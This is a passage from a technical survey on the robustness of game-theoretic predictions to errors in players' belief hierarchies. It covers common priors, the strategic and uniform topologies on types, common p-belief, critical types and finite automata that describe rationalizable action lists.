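Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, showed that finite common-prior types are dense in the product topology. His construction replaces a difference in opinion with a difference in information. Suppose there is common certainty that player 1 gives L probability 2/3 and player 2 gives R probability 2/3, which no common prior allows. In the trade game, saying yes is then worth 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 to each player if the other says yes, so yes is rationalizable.

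To match them up to second order, Lipman makes four copies of each state and treats all eight copies as equally likely. Each player learns only which of these groups contains the true copy:

| | Player 1's groups | Player 2's groups |
|---|---|---|
| **First group** | L1, L2, R1 | R1, R2, L1 |
| **Second group** | L3, L4, R2 | R3, R4, L2 |
| **Third group** | R3, R4 | L3, L4 |

If the true copy is L1, player 1 considers L1, L2 and R1 possible and so gives L probability 2/3. In each of these copies, player 2 is in the first or second group and gives R probability 2/3. Player 1 is therefore certain of player 2's belief, just as in the original model. The models differ at the next order, because player 1 thinks player 2 may be in the second group, where player 2 considers R3 and R4 possible, and in those copies player 1 is certain of R.

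With 2ᴺ copies of each state, the beliefs at L1 match the original ones up to order N and differ only at higher orders. As N grows, the types at L1 therefore converge to the disagreeing types in the product topology.

The mismatch is enough to stop trade in the trade game. In the model with four copies, each player refuses in their own third group, player 1 because the state is certainly R and player 2 because it is certainly L. In the second group, player 2 could gain only in R3 or R4, where player 1 refuses, so player 2 refuses too. Player 1 refuses in the second group for the same reason. In the first group, player 1 can gain only in L1, since player 2 refuses in L2, so saying yes is worth at most (1 − 2 − 2)/3 = −1.

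Adding copies lengthens this argument but doesn't change the result. For every N, saying yes at L1 requires a tolerance of exactly 1, compared with 0 for the types being imitated.

If the players disagree about which states are possible, as when player 1 is certain of L and player 2 is certain of R, one can first assign a tiny probability to the state each player has ruled out. *Finite order implications of common priors in infinite models* (Lipman, 2010) extends the analysis to models with infinitely many states, where a common prior also prevents the probabilities that different players give to increasingly remote states from shrinking at different rates.

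In the 2003 paper, Lipman warned that behaviour is not continuous in the product topology, and that his result does not make models without a common prior uninteresting. He suggested that, since a common prior restricts finitely many orders of belief so little, its main force must come from the infinite hierarchy as a whole. For instance, people with a common prior never have common certainty of gains from a purely speculative trade, but this theorem no longer holds if common certainty is replaced with many orders of certainty.

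Chen and colleagues' 2017 paper strengthens the negative result by proving that the types without a common prior include a set that is open and dense in the strategic topology. Every type therefore has types arbitrarily close to it that common-prior types cannot approximate. In their view, a researcher who assumes a common prior has no general guarantee of accurate predictions and must check the assumption in each application. The theorem counts a type as having a common prior only if the prior gives that type positive probability, so it does not directly cover models with a continuum of types, such as the global game.

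### Open sets of types with several actions

Yildiz found that types with a single rationalizable action form an open and dense set under the product topology. This is not true under the strategic topology. An action is strictly rationalizable if it survives even when players may use only actions that beat every alternative by some fixed positive margin. Under common certainty of the good state in the investment game, both actions are strictly rationalizable, because investing is better by 1 if the other player invests and staying out is better by 2 if the other stays out.

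Chen and colleagues (2010) explain that the types for which a given action is strictly rationalizable form an open set in the strategic topology. The types for which both investing and staying out are strictly rationalizable therefore also form an open set. This set contains s∞ and every type cₙ with n ≥ 4, but none of the senders in the electronic mail game. Every type in it has two rationalizable actions, so the types with only one rationalizable action cannot be dense.

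This doesn't contradict the structure theorem, whose sequences converge in the product topology. In its version of the investment game with θ = 0.4, the types dₖ match common certainty up to order k, but their beliefs end with a player for whom investing is dominant. For every dₖ with k ≥ 1, staying out is rationalizable only with a tolerance of at least 0.4, because the type expects the other player to invest and would give up a payoff of 0.4 by staying out. Under common certainty, staying out is rationalizable with no tolerance. The types therefore don't converge to their product limit in the strategic topology.

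A researcher who has reason to think that a model is close to the truth in the strategic topology, and not only accurate about finitely many orders of belief, can expect the model's strictly rationalizable actions to remain rationalizable despite small errors.

### Why payoffs must be bounded

Any finite bound M gives the same topology, because multiplying all the payoffs in a game by a constant multiplies every value of h by that constant. Without a bound, rescaling could make any difference in h arbitrarily large. A difference of 0.001 between two types in some game would become 1,000 if the payoffs were multiplied by a million. Any two types with different hierarchies differ in some game, so the distance d between them would be infinite, and the topology would be discrete.

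The types cₙ, for example, approach common certainty because the bad state has probability 1/n and a player can lose at most 2M in it. If payoffs had no bound, then for each n there would be a game in which a player who chose the wrong action in the bad state would lose n². The expected loss would be n, which would grow as the players became more certain of the good state.

Some results in auction theory depend on payoffs of this kind. If bidders' private values are even slightly correlated, a seller can in theory take all of the bidders' gains by attaching side bets to their bids. Suppose a bidder with a low value thinks a rival's value is equally likely to be high or low, while a bidder with a high value thinks the rival's value is high with probability 0.51. The seller can require anyone who bids low to pay K if the rival's value turns out to be high and receive K if it turns out to be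 low. The bet is fair for a low-value bidder, but a high-value bidder who bids low loses 0.02K on average. To cancel a gain of 10 from bidding low, K must be 500. If the probability were 0.501, K would have to be 5,000.

As the types' beliefs become more similar, the stakes have to grow without limit. Dekel and colleagues therefore doubt that their topology, which treats such types as nearly the same, can be used to settle how general this result is.

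With a bound on payoffs, d is well defined but hard to calculate, because doing so in principle means comparing the two types' tolerances in infinitely many games. A single game can prove that a sequence does not converge, but proving convergence requires an argument that covers all games, like the one for cₙ. Dekel and colleagues had no general test that uses only the types' beliefs.

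## What two types must believe in common to behave alike

A test based only on beliefs already existed for one important case when Dekel and colleagues defined the strategic topology. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) examined when players who almost have common certainty of the payoffs behave like players who have it. Certainty at many orders is not enough, as the electronic mail game shows. Monderer and Samet's condition, common p-belief, requires a probability of at least p at every order, with the same p throughout. Yi-Chun Chen, Alfredo Di Tillio, Eduardo Faingold and Siyang Xiong later extended this idea from a single event to a player's whole belief hierarchy.

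### Common p-belief

Take an event E, such as "the state is good", and let Bᵖ(E) be the event that both players give E a probability of at least p. E is common p-belief when every event in the list

Bᵖ(E), Bᵖ(E ∩ Bᵖ(E)), Bᵖ(E ∩ Bᵖ(E ∩ Bᵖ(E))), …

occurs, where ∩ means "and". Each step concerns the probability that E is true and that the previous step holds as well. A player might give probability 0.9 to E and 0.9 to the other player's believing it, but only 0.8 to both together. That player passes the second step for p = 0.8 but not for p = 0.9.

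We can establish common p-belief without checking the infinite list of conditions one by one. If Cᵖ(E) is the event that E is common p-belief, then Cᵖ(E) = Bᵖ(E ∩ Cᵖ(E)). So it is enough to find a group of types in which every member assigns probability at least p to the event that E is true and the other player's type is also in the group.

Chen and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with an example from Monderer and Samet. The state is equally likely to be good or bad, and an outsider announces it, but each player independently mishears with probability 0.05. A player who heard "good" assigns probability 0.95², or 0.9025, to the state being good and the other player having heard "good" too. The players who heard "good" therefore form a group of the required kind, and the good state is common 0.9025-belief among them. As mistakes become rarer, this probability approaches 1.

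In the electronic mail game, the good state is never common p-belief for p near 1. With α = 0.1, the receiver r₀, who got no messages, gives the good state probability 0.474. For any p above that, r₀ fails the first step. The sender s₁ is certain that the state is good but gives probability 0.526 to facing r₀, so s₁ fails the second step. Each later type fails one step after the type before it. For p = 0.474, r₀, s₁ and all later types form a group of the required kind. r₀ gives probability 0.474 to the state being good and the sender being s₁, and all the others are certain that the state is good and that they face a member of the group. The good state is therefore common 0.474-belief whenever at least one message is sent, however many follow. More reliable computers bring this figure closer to one half, but never above it.

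These steps match the rounds of deletion in the investment game. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, investing is worthwhile only if success has probability at least 2/3. The first round rules out investing for types that give the good state a lower probability than that. The next round rules it out for types that give probability less than 2/3 to the state being good and the opponent still being able to invest, and later rounds repeat this test. Investing is therefore rationalizable exactly for the types with common 2/3-belief in the good state. A tolerance of ε lowers the threshold to (2 − ε)/3. At the tolerance of 0.58 found earlier for the senders, the threshold is 0.474. Players who heard "good" in the announcement example can invest with no tolerance, even though they are less sure of the state than the senders.

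The same condition works for every game. A sequence of types converges strategically to common certainty of a state if and only if, for every p below 1, the state is common p-belief for all types far enough along the sequence. The condition is sufficient because, as with the types cₙ, players with common p-belief can reuse the forecasts made under common certainty, with a tolerance of at most 2M(1 − p). Monderer and Samet proved their own theorem for Nash equilibrium in models with a common prior, and they measured the probability of such common belief before players learn their types.

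### Closeness at every order

Many types have no common certainty of a state. The optimist in the earlier example gives θ = 1 probability 0.8 and also has beliefs about the other player's beliefs. Another type can behave similarly only if its beliefs resemble the optimist's at every level. *Uniform topologies on types* (Chen and colleagues, 2010) develops a distance for such comparisons. According to *Topologies on Types: Connections* (Chen and Xiong, 2008), Di Tillio and Faingold introduced this distance in 2007.

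The definition proceeds one order at a time. Two payoff states are at distance 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. For k ≥ 1, let

dᵏ(t, t′) = the smallest δ such that t[E] ≤ t′[E^δ] + δ for every event E,

where E concerns the payoff state and the other player's beliefs up to order k − 1, and E^δ also includes everything within δ of E by the distances already defined. (Strictly, dᵏ is the greatest lower bound of such δ.) This is the "Prohorov" distance between probability distributions. It is small if t′ gives nearly the same probabilities as t to nearly the same beliefs. The uniform-weak distance is the largest of all these distances:

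D(t, t′) = sup dᵏ(t, t′) over all k.

Unlike the product distance, D gives every order of belief full weight. Every sender from s₁ onwards assigns probability 0.526 to facing a receiver one step behind, so under D its distance from s∞, the sender with common certainty of the good state, is 0.526.

Changing the reliability of the messages is a much smaller error. If α rises from 0.1 to 0.11, each type's probabilities change by less than 0.003, as do the opponents' beliefs at each order, so D between a type and its counterpart is less than 0.003.

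The 2010 paper's main theorem is that, in every game with payoffs between −M and M, the tolerances two types need for any given action differ by at most 4M · D(t, t′). With M = 2, the change in α can therefore alter a tolerance by at most 0.023. In the investment game, it alters the tolerance for investing by 0.008.

A small difference at each of infinitely many orders doesn't build up. Suppose t and t′ are within δ of each other and an action is rationalizable for t. The forecast that justifies the action for t may not work for t′, because two opponents with similar beliefs may have different surviving actions. Chen and colleagues instead compare the action with one alternative at a time, choosing the forecast that most favours the action in each comparison. A minimax theorem shows that these separate comparisons are enough.

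They then group opponents by the actions that survive for them and rank every combination of a payoff state and a group from most to least favourable. By induction, if one opponent is within δ of another, every action that survives for the second also survives for the first once the tolerance rises by 4Mδ. So for any cutoff in the ranking, t′ assigns at most δ less probability than t to doing at least that well. The payoff advantage of the action over the alternative varies by at most 4M across the ranking, so the loss is at most 4Mδ. The loss doesn't grow with the order of belief because every round uses the same allowance.

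The result depends on using the Prohorov distance. Suppose a type assigns probability 0.99 to the good state with an opponent of the same type, and 0.01 to the bad state with an opponent who has common certainty of the bad state. The good state is then common 0.99-belief, so this type behaves much like one with common certainty of the good state, and D between the two types is 0.01. But the first type's expectation of its opponent's probability of the good state is only about 0.98, its hundredth-order expectation is about 0.37, and still higher orders approach zero. A distance that compared these expectations at every order would put the two types far apart, even if 0.01 were replaced by a millionth.

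When the limit is a finite type, closeness in D is also necessary for similar behaviour. Dekel and colleagues' reporting game can't be used to prove this, so Chen and colleagues instead let each player report a distribution over the payoff states and the types in a finite model. A proper scoring rule rewards accuracy as long as the other player reports a distribution that belongs to a type in the model. If the other player reports anything else, a player who has reported a distribution belonging to a type in the model receives a heavy penalty.

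Players whose types belong to the model can all report truthfully. A player whose first-order belief is too far from a given type's can't justify that type's report, and neither can a player who thinks such an opponent too likely. The failure spreads to higher orders of belief, as it does in the electronic mail game. A single game with a fixed number of actions can therefore detect a gap of a given size at any order. Around a finite type, convergence in D is equivalent to convergence in the strategic topology.

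### One finite model for all games

Dekel and colleagues also introduced a stricter topology, the uniform strategic topology, which uses the largest gap in tolerance over all games, without giving less weight to games with many actions. The bound of 4M · D applies directly to this gap. In 2017 Chen and colleagues proved the converse for all types, finite or infinite, so the uniform strategic topology and the uniform-weak topology are the same.

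Finite types are dense in the strategic topology but not in this one. Chen and Xiong report that Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris had conjectured this but relied on a proposition that turned out to be false. The 2010 proof by Chen and colleagues uses a version of the electronic mail game. Every type except the sender who knows that the state is bad assigns probability 2/3 to the opponent being one step behind and 1/3 to the opponent being one step ahead. Any two different types of the same player are then at least 2/3 apart in D.

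Suppose a finite type is less than 1/3 from a type in the electronic mail game. It must give positive probability to some type less than 1/3 from the opponent's type one step ahead, since otherwise the probabilities would differ by 1/3. That type must give positive probability to a type close to the next one along, and so on. The types in this chain are all different, because the electronic mail game types they are close to are so far apart, so no finite model can contain them all. Every finite type is therefore at least 1/3 from every type in the game. Chen and colleagues show that the corresponding gap in tolerances is at least M/6.

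Every finite type also has types close to it that no sequence of finite types converges to. For example, shifting 1 per cent of a finite type's probability to the beliefs of a receiver in the electronic mail game produces such a type at a distance of at most 0.01. Finite types are therefore "nowhere dense", meaning that the set of finite types and all their limits contains no non-empty open set.

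This doesn't matter much to a researcher who studies one auction and can choose a finite model to suit it. It matters more in mechanism design, where the designer chooses the game. A finite model of the bidders that is accurate enough for one set of rules may be inaccurate for another with more possible bids, and no finite model is certain to be accurate enough for every set of rules.

### Frames

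D is too strict for the strategic topology, which allows the rate of convergence to depend on the game. For instance, the types of players who treat n messages as common certainty of the good state converge strategically to the types in the electronic mail game as n grows, although the distance D between them never shrinks towards zero. *Characterizing the Strategic Impact of Misspecified Beliefs* (Chen and colleagues, 2017) finds the right condition by comparing beliefs about fewer events.

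In any one game, a player only needs to distinguish opponents by which actions survive for them. There are finitely many possible sets of surviving actions, so grouping types by these sets divides each player's types into finitely many cells. A type's own surviving actions depend only on its beliefs about the payoff state and the other player's cell, so any two types that share those beliefs are in the same cell. Chen and colleagues use the term "frame" for any division of each player's part of the universal type space into finitely many measurable cells that has this property.

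For example, we can call a player confident if they give the good state probability at least 2/3. Dividing each player's types into confident and unconfident ones gives a frame, because a type's beliefs about the state determine its cell. Dividing types only by whether they give probability at least 2/3 to the other player being confident does not give a frame, because a player's cell no longer shows whether they are confident. Two types can then have the same beliefs about the state and the other player's cell but disagree about whether the other player is confident, which can put them in different cells. Using both distinctions together gives a frame with four cells for each player.

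The frame for the investment game has two cells, although it depends on beliefs of every order. One cell contains the types that have common 2/3-belief in the good state and can therefore invest, and the other contains all remaining types. This division is a frame because a type belongs to the first cell exactly when it assigns probability at least 2/3 to the event that the state is good and the opponent's type is also in that cell.

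To measure distance on a frame, Chen and colleagues use the same recursion as for D but consider only events that combine payoff states with cells. They start by treating all types of a player as equally close. On the two-cell frame, every type in the investing cell assigns the good state probability at least 2/3, while r₀ assigns it 0.474, so r₀ is at least 0.193 from every type in that cell. The sender s₁ assigns probability only 0.474 to facing a receiver closer than that, so s₁ is also at least 0.193 away. The same holds for r₁, s₂ and every later type, so the senders are never within 0.193 of s∞ on this frame. The payoffs from success and failure in the investment game differ by 3, and three times 0.193 is the familiar tolerance of 0.58.

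The characterisation theorem is that types converge in the strategic topology if and only if, on every frame, these distances shrink to zero uniformly over the orders of belief. The rate may differ between frames, just as it may between games.

Players who treat n messages as common certainty pass this test. D depends on whether the receiver has exactly fifty messages, exactly fifty-one and so on, but a frame has too few cells to separate all these cases. The earlier argument about sets of surviving actions therefore applies to cells too. On any given frame, the distance from each original type to its finite counterpart is exactly zero when n is large enough.

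It would be enough to check convergence on the frames that games generate, but finding those frames requires solving the games. The general definition of a frame avoids this by mentioning only beliefs, but it also includes frames that no game generates, such as the one that divides players by whether their probability for the good state is a rational number. The theorem still requires checking every frame, and Chen and colleagues give no general estimate of how hard that is.

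A simpler condition is also necessary for a sequence of types to converge strategically to t: any event that is common p-belief for t must have a slightly larger version that is common belief, with a slightly lower p, for types far enough along the sequence. This condition is not always sufficient, since Chen and colleagues found a sequence that meets it without converging strategically. It is sufficient when t is finite, so the idea that Monderer and Samet applied to common certainty of a state also works for finite models with uncertain payoffs.

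### How rare are common priors?

The 2017 paper also applies these results to common priors. It shows that types without a common prior contain an open and dense set in the strategic topology, but this theorem does not cover models in which no single type has positive probability. A second theorem covers those models by comparing whole type spaces, which count as close only if every type in each has a close counterpart in the other. Type spaces without a common prior also contain an open and dense set, even when the closeness of types is measured in the product topology.

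Lipman showed that common-prior types are dense in the product topology, but his example of disagreement shows why this result does not extend to type spaces. Player 1 gives state L probability 2/3 and player 2 gives it 1/3. In any type space close to this one, all of player 1's types give L at least 0.6, say, and all of player 2's give it at most 0.4. A common prior would have to give L at least 0.6 and at most 0.4, which is impossible. Lipman's models avoid the contradiction by adding types that have no counterpart in the original space and hold quite different beliefs, such as a player 1 who is certain of R.

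Common priors can be a good approximation even though they are rare in this sense. Two players who disagree by one percentage point may have no common prior and still behave almost exactly like players who have one. The theorems don't show how much assuming a common prior distorts the predictions in a given application.

### Critical types

One can also ask, for a single type, whether every sequence that converges to it in the product topology also converges to it in the strategic topology. In *Critical Types*, Ely and Pęski call the type regular if so and critical if not. They prove that a type is critical if and only if, for some p above zero, it has common p-belief in an event that is closed in the product topology and rules out at least one possibility.

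The condition is very weak, since p can be tiny. Suppose a type has common p-belief in the good state, and change the investment game so that a failed investment loses L instead of 2. Investing is then rationalizable for any type with common L/(1 + L)-belief in the good state, which includes this type if L is small enough. A copy can match the type's beliefs up to a high order but end every chain with a dummy who is certain that the state is bad. Like the layered copies of s∞, this copy can invest only with a tolerance of L, however many orders it matches, while the original needs no tolerance.

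By this argument even s₁ is critical, because the good state is common 0.474-belief for it. Every finite type is also critical, because it has common certainty that the players' types belong to a finite list. According to Chen and colleagues, almost all types in models with a common prior are critical too.

A regular type has to be much stranger. If Ann's type is regular, the good state can't be common 0.01-belief for her. She must therefore be more than 99 per cent sure that either the state is bad or Bob is more than 99 per cent sure that either the state is bad or she is more than 99 per cent sure, and so on for a finite number of steps, the last of which is one of them being more than 99 per cent sure that the state is bad. The bad state can't be common 0.01-belief for her either, and neither can any other closed event that rules something out. The same is true for any positive probability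 in place of 0.01. Ely and Pęski concede that regular types may be inconvenient to use in applications.

Nevertheless, they prove that regular types are generic in the product topology, meaning that the set of regular types contains the intersection of countably many open dense sets. Critical types are therefore topologically small, even though they include nearly every type that economists use. One could take this as a warning that standard models are unrepresentative and their predictions unusually fragile.

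That conclusion depends on the topology. Chen and colleagues prove that critical types are open and dense in the strategic topology. They are dense because finite types are critical and are themselves dense. Openness is plausible because strategically close types share common beliefs to nearly the same degree, in slightly larger events. In the uniform strategic topology, no type is regular, because every type is the limit in the product topology of some sequence that does not converge uniformly. The conclusion may also depend on the class of games. The working paper *Critical Types in Dynamic Games* extends the analysis to games with several moves and overturns some of Ely and Pęski's results.

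Choosing a regular type doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a researcher knows a player's beliefs only up to order k. Some regular type matches those beliefs, and its behaviour is continuous in the product topology, but critical types match them too. If the player's true type is critical, the regular model may predict its behaviour badly in some game. Continuity ensures only that errors do little harm when they are confined to sufficiently high orders, and those orders may lie beyond k.

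So the rarity of critical types gives little reason to abandon ordinary models. The common beliefs that make a type critical often describe something real, such as the players' shared understanding that an announcement was audible. For a finite model, a researcher can ask whether the likely errors leave these common beliefs approximately intact. If they do, then in any game, every action that was rationalizable in the model remains nearly rationalizable.

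## How much of a type matters in one given game

The universal type space separates any two types that behave differently in at least one game. Studying a single auction or currency attack requires much less detail about players' beliefs. In *Strategic Type Spaces*, Olivier Gossner and Rafael Veiel fix one game with finitely many players, actions and payoff states, and keep only the information about each player's beliefs needed to delete actions in that game. This reduces each type to a list of action sets, and a diagram with finitely many nodes generates every list that can occur.

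### Lists of surviving actions

A type's ICR hierarchy is the sequence of action sets that remain after each round, starting with round 0, when nothing has been deleted. In the electronic mail game, for example, a sender who has sent ten messages keeps both actions through round 19 and only staying out from round 20 on. A sender with common certainty of the good state keeps both actions in every round.

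Dekel and colleagues proved that the actions surviving round k depend only on beliefs up to order k, so a type's belief hierarchy determines its ICR hierarchy. The converse is false. In the investment game, suppose two players have common certainty that each gives the good state probability 0.7. Investing is then worth 0.1 to a player who expects the other to invest, so both actions survive every round. Both also survive every round when the probability is 0.9, so the ICR hierarchy is the same in the two cases even though the beliefs differ.

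Deleted actions never return, so the list of a player with m actions changes at most m − 1 times. The sets it passes through and the rounds at which it changes determine the whole list. There are therefore only countably many lists, whereas there are uncountably many belief hierarchies, and even uncountably many first-order beliefs.

### The smallest quotient

A quotient of a type space puts types into groups and treats each group as a single point. In an ordinary type space, a map πᵢ gives each type one belief about θ and the other player's type. In a quotient the map runs the other way:

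βᵢ: Δ(Θ × Sⱼ) → Sᵢ,

where Sᵢ and Sⱼ are the two players' sets of groups. Each belief about θ and the other player's group leads to one group, and many beliefs may lead to the same one. Every type space must fit this scheme, so two types with the same belief about θ and the other player's group always belong together. The frames that Chen and colleagues used to describe strategic convergence are quotients of this kind.

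This condition alone would let a modeller put all types in one group, which usually discards everything that matters. *Essays on Information Economics* (Veiel, 2025) gives a second condition. If the other players' behaviour depends only on their groups, each player must have a best response that depends only on their own group. The later paper states this condition round by round, so that a player's group determines which actions survive each round. A quotient that meets both conditions is called a strategic quotient.

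The universal type space is a strategic quotient for every game. At the other extreme, one group per player is enough when θ doesn't affect payoffs. Whatever Row and Column from the first example believe about tomorrow's weather, Row's list is {U, D}, {U, D} and then {U} forever.

Every strategic quotient separates types at least as finely as the ICR hierarchies do, because two types in the same group must have the same action set at every round. The ICR hierarchies also form a strategic quotient. A player's belief about θ and the other player's whole list determines a belief about θ and the other player's action set at round k, which determines the player's own set at round k + 1. Repeating this for every k gives the player's own list. The ICR hierarchies are therefore the smallest strategic quotient, and any other smallest one differs only in its labels. Gossner and Veiel call it the strategic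 type space.

For a list to count as possible, some belief must produce its first k rounds for each k, but it isn't obvious that a single belief produces all of them. Bob's hierarchy failed at this step in Heifetz and Samet's example, but *Strategic Type Spaces* proves that such a belief always exists in a finite game. The proof takes a list that stops changing at some round and a belief that produces a long enough beginning of it. It then replaces each opponent's list in that belief with one that has the same early rounds but keeps its actions for as long as possible afterwards. These replacement lists all stop changing within a fixed number of rounds, so the player's own list does too. Giving opponents more surviving actions never removes any of the player's own, and it adds none here because the early rounds are unchanged and deleted actions never return.

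### Why finitely many nodes are enough

A finite automaton is a diagram with finitely many nodes, arrows between them and a starting node. Here each node is labelled with a set of actions, and each infinite path from the starting node gives a list of these sets. The main theorem is that for each player in any finite game, there is a finite automaton whose lists are exactly the player's possible ICR hierarchies.

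In the construction, each beginning of a list (its first few rounds) leads to a node, and two beginnings lead to the same node if they allow exactly the same continuations. There are infinitely many beginnings, so proving the theorem requires showing that they lead to only finitely many nodes.

Because action sets only shrink, the beginning of a list consists of a limited number of stretches during which the set stays the same. There are finitely many sequences of shrinking sets, so only the lengths of the stretches can vary without limit. One can test whether a list is possible by checking the first and last round of each stretch and the final set, because a shrinking list that has the same set at both ends of a stretch has that set throughout.

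Suppose we choose a few rounds and collect all the combinations of action sets that a player's list can have at those rounds and in the end. There are finitely many possible collections because there are finitely many actions. Moving all the chosen rounds one round later changes the players' collections by a fixed rule, because each player best responds to beliefs about θ and the others' earlier combinations. Repeating a fixed rule on finitely many possibilities eventually produces a cycle. If the cycle has length 2 and has started by the time we have waited 50 rounds, waiting 50 rounds has the same effect as waiting 52. Each waiting time is therefore one of finitely many kinds, and so is each beginning.

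Belief hierarchies do not repeat in this way, because each order of belief is a distribution over a larger set than the last. The theorem is limited in practice because its proof gives no workable method for computing the automaton from the payoffs, and in some games the cycle may be long.

### A dominant action that both players share

In the first of the paper's two examples, each player chooses a or b. The game is symmetric, and a player's own payoffs are:

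| | Good state, other plays a | Good state, other plays b | Bad state, other plays a | Bad state, other plays b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The players want to match in the good state, while b is better by 1 in the bad state whatever the other player does. So a is a best response only if a player gives probability at least 1/2 to the state being good and the other player choosing a. In round 1, a player can forecast that the other will always choose a, so a survives if the player gives the good state probability at least 1/2. In later rounds, a survives if the player gives probability at least 1/2 to the state being good and the opponent still having both actions.

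Action b always survives, because every opponent keeps b, and a player can always expect the opponent to play it. The set {a, b} can therefore stay the same or shrink to {b}, but it can never become {a}. The automaton has two nodes, with arrows from {a, b} to itself and to {b}, and from {b} to itself.

Depending on a player's type, action a can be eliminated in any round or never. Type 0 is certain that the state is bad and that the opponent is also type 0. For t ≥ 1, type t is certain that the state is good and that the opponent is type t − 1. Action a is eliminated for type t in round t + 1, and it is never eliminated for a type with common certainty of the good state. In this game, a player's beliefs matter only through the round in which a is eliminated, if it ever is.

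### Different dominant actions

The second example keeps the good state but changes the bad one. In the bad state, player 1 now gets 1 from b and 0 from a, and player 2 gets 1 from a and 0 from b, whatever the other does. A player's set falls to a single action under these conditions:

| | Falls to {a} if this exceeds 1/2 | Falls to {b} if this exceeds 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | Probability of the good state with an opponent at {a} | Probability of the bad state, or of the good state with an opponent at {b} |
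| **Player 2** | Probability of the bad state, or of the good state with an opponent at {a} | Probability of the good state with an opponent at {b} |

Before round 1 nobody has lost an action, so in that round player 1 can fall only to {b} and player 2 only to {a}. In round 2, player 1 may be facing an opponent who has just fallen to {a}, and so can fall to {a} too. Player 1 cannot fall to {b} in round 2, because no type of player 2 is at {b} yet, and if player 1's probability for {b} was too low in round 1, it is still too low. In round 3, player 1 can fall to {b} but not to {a}, because the only types of player 2 that changed in round 2 fell to {b}.

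The pattern continues forever. Player 1's remaining actions can shrink to {b} only in odd rounds and to {a} only in even rounds, and the reverse is true for player 2. A player who still has both actions must therefore be at one of two nodes, depending on whether the next round is odd or even. Both nodes are labeled {a, b}, and each has an arrow to the other. Together with the nodes for {a} and {b}, this gives the automaton four nodes. The two players can share the diagram, but they start at different nodes.

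A variant of the electronic mail game shows that every path can occur. Type 0 of each player is certain of the bad state and of facing type 0. Every later type t is certain of the good state and assigns probability 2/3 to facing type t − 1 and 1/3 to facing type t + 1. Type t loses an action in round t + 1. Player 1's type 10 is therefore left with b and type 11 with a, although their beliefs agree for the first ten orders.

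Veiel obtains the same four nodes from a game in which two players choose technologies for a joint project. In the good state, the project succeeds if their choices match. In the bad state it fails, and each player does better with their own favourite. Even in the good state, the players disagree about which match is better, which changes the probabilities at which actions disappear but not the diagram.

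### Could one keep even less?

The rounds in which actions are eliminated can contain information that is lost if only the surviving actions are recorded. Gossner and Veiel show this in a follow-up paper, for players with a common prior. They combine the payoffs of the first example with a chain of types like that of the electronic mail game, and every type ends with {b}. Now suppose the bad state has probability 0.1 and each player learns only their own final set. Since everyone learns {b}, they learn nothing about the state, so they all give the good state probability 0.9 and a survives.

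If each player instead learns their whole list, and each has only two actions, repeating the deletion gives the same lists. This is because a player who knows only their list holds the average of the beliefs of all the types that share it, and with two actions, averaging beliefs that lead to the same list always gives a belief that leads to that list.

With three actions this can fail. Suppose a yields 0 if the other player chooses z and 1 otherwise, b yields 0 if the other player chooses y and 1 otherwise, and c always yields 2/3. A player who is certain that the other's surviving set is {x, y} can justify a and b but not c, since a is certain to yield 1. The same two actions survive for a player who is certain of {x, z}, since b is then certain to yield 1. But a player who considers the two sets equally likely can forecast y from one and z from the other. Both a and b then yield 1/2 on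 average, so c is best. Gossner and Veiel solve this by adding a label from a finite list at the first and last rounds of each stretch, which separates beliefs that should not be averaged and keeps the number of possible descriptions countable.

They also show that, for a given game, finite models with a common prior can approximate the joint probabilities of θ and the players' final action sets in any common-prior model. This is compatible with the trade game of Dekel and colleagues, because the types that finite common-prior models could not approximate there had no common prior themselves.

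### What one game cannot settle

The description depends on the game. In the first example, the list has both actions in every round whether players have common certainty that the good state has probability 0.6 or common certainty that it has probability 0.7. But only the players with 0.7 accept the earlier bet that requires a probability of at least 0.65. Two types with the same list in one game may therefore be far apart in the strategic topology.

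Even within one game, the lists are a poor measure of closeness. In the first example, the lists of types 1, 2, 3 and so on converge round by round to the list that keeps both actions forever, but each of these types ends with only b. Veiel notes this failure and suggests that uniform convergence would restore continuity. For the lists themselves, uniform convergence would be very strict. Two action sets either match or don't, so no two different lists would count as close. The lists also don't show how narrowly an action failed. With common certainty that the good state has probability 0.499, action a disappears in round 1, although it is only 0.002 short of being a best response.

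It is unclear how far the approach extends to infinite games. *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Infinite Games* shows that ICR is well defined when the action sets are compact and the payoffs continuous, so lists of surviving actions may still be useful. But in the two-player beauty contest the surviving set shrinks in every round, so a finite automaton, which has only finitely many labels, cannot describe even this one list.

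Under interim independent rationalizability, a list of action sets may omit information about which correlations a player can expect. Ely and Pęski recorded enough information to cover all games, but it is an open question whether adding a finite amount of information at each round would be enough for a single game. Bayesian Nash equilibrium can also depend on correlation that the lists omit, and it has no rounds of deletion from which to build the lists.

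## Comparing information structures before types are drawn

A regulator sets banks' disclosure rules before anyone has seen the figures, so it has to compare whole information structures, meaning type spaces with a common prior, instead of single types. Two structures count as close if, in every game, they lead to nearly the same equilibrium outcomes, where an outcome gives the probability of each combination of actions and payoff state. Types that almost never occur can then be ignored, unless they change what more likely types do. Chen and colleagues compared type spaces more strictly, requiring every type in each space to have a close counterpart in the other.

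### Fixed states and fixed labels

Monderer and Samet proposed the first such measure in 1996, and Kajii and Morris proposed another in 1998. Kambhampati (2025), in *Payoff Continuity in Games of Incomplete Information Across Models of Knowledge*, describes the two measures and proves how they are related. Both make the payoffs of approximate Bayesian Nash equilibria continuous across all games with bounded payoffs. If players had to optimise exactly, only the discrete topology would make equilibrium payoffs continuous.

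Monderer and Samet fix a set of states of the world and a prior over it. Each player's information is a partition of the states into cells, and the player learns only which cell contains the true state. Suppose a number between 0 and 100 is drawn at random. Ann learns whether it is above 50 in one structure and whether it is above 51 in the other, while Bob learns nothing in either. Unless the number is between 50 and 51, Ann's cells in the two structures are nearly the same, with at most 2 per cent of either lying outside the other.

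The distance between two structures is the smallest ε for which, with probability at least 1 − ε, each player's two cells differ by at most ε in this sense and this fact is common (1 − ε)-belief. In the example, the distance is 0.02. The exceptional numbers have a prior probability of 0.01, and neither player ever assigns them a probability above 0.02.

Kajii and Morris instead fix a set of labelled types for each player and vary the prior over states and types. Two priors are close if they give every event nearly the same probability and if, with high probability, there is approximate common belief that each player's type has nearly the same beliefs under both priors. This measure depends on the labels, so swapping the names "optimist" and "pessimist" in the earlier example gives a prior far from the old one, although nobody's information has changed.

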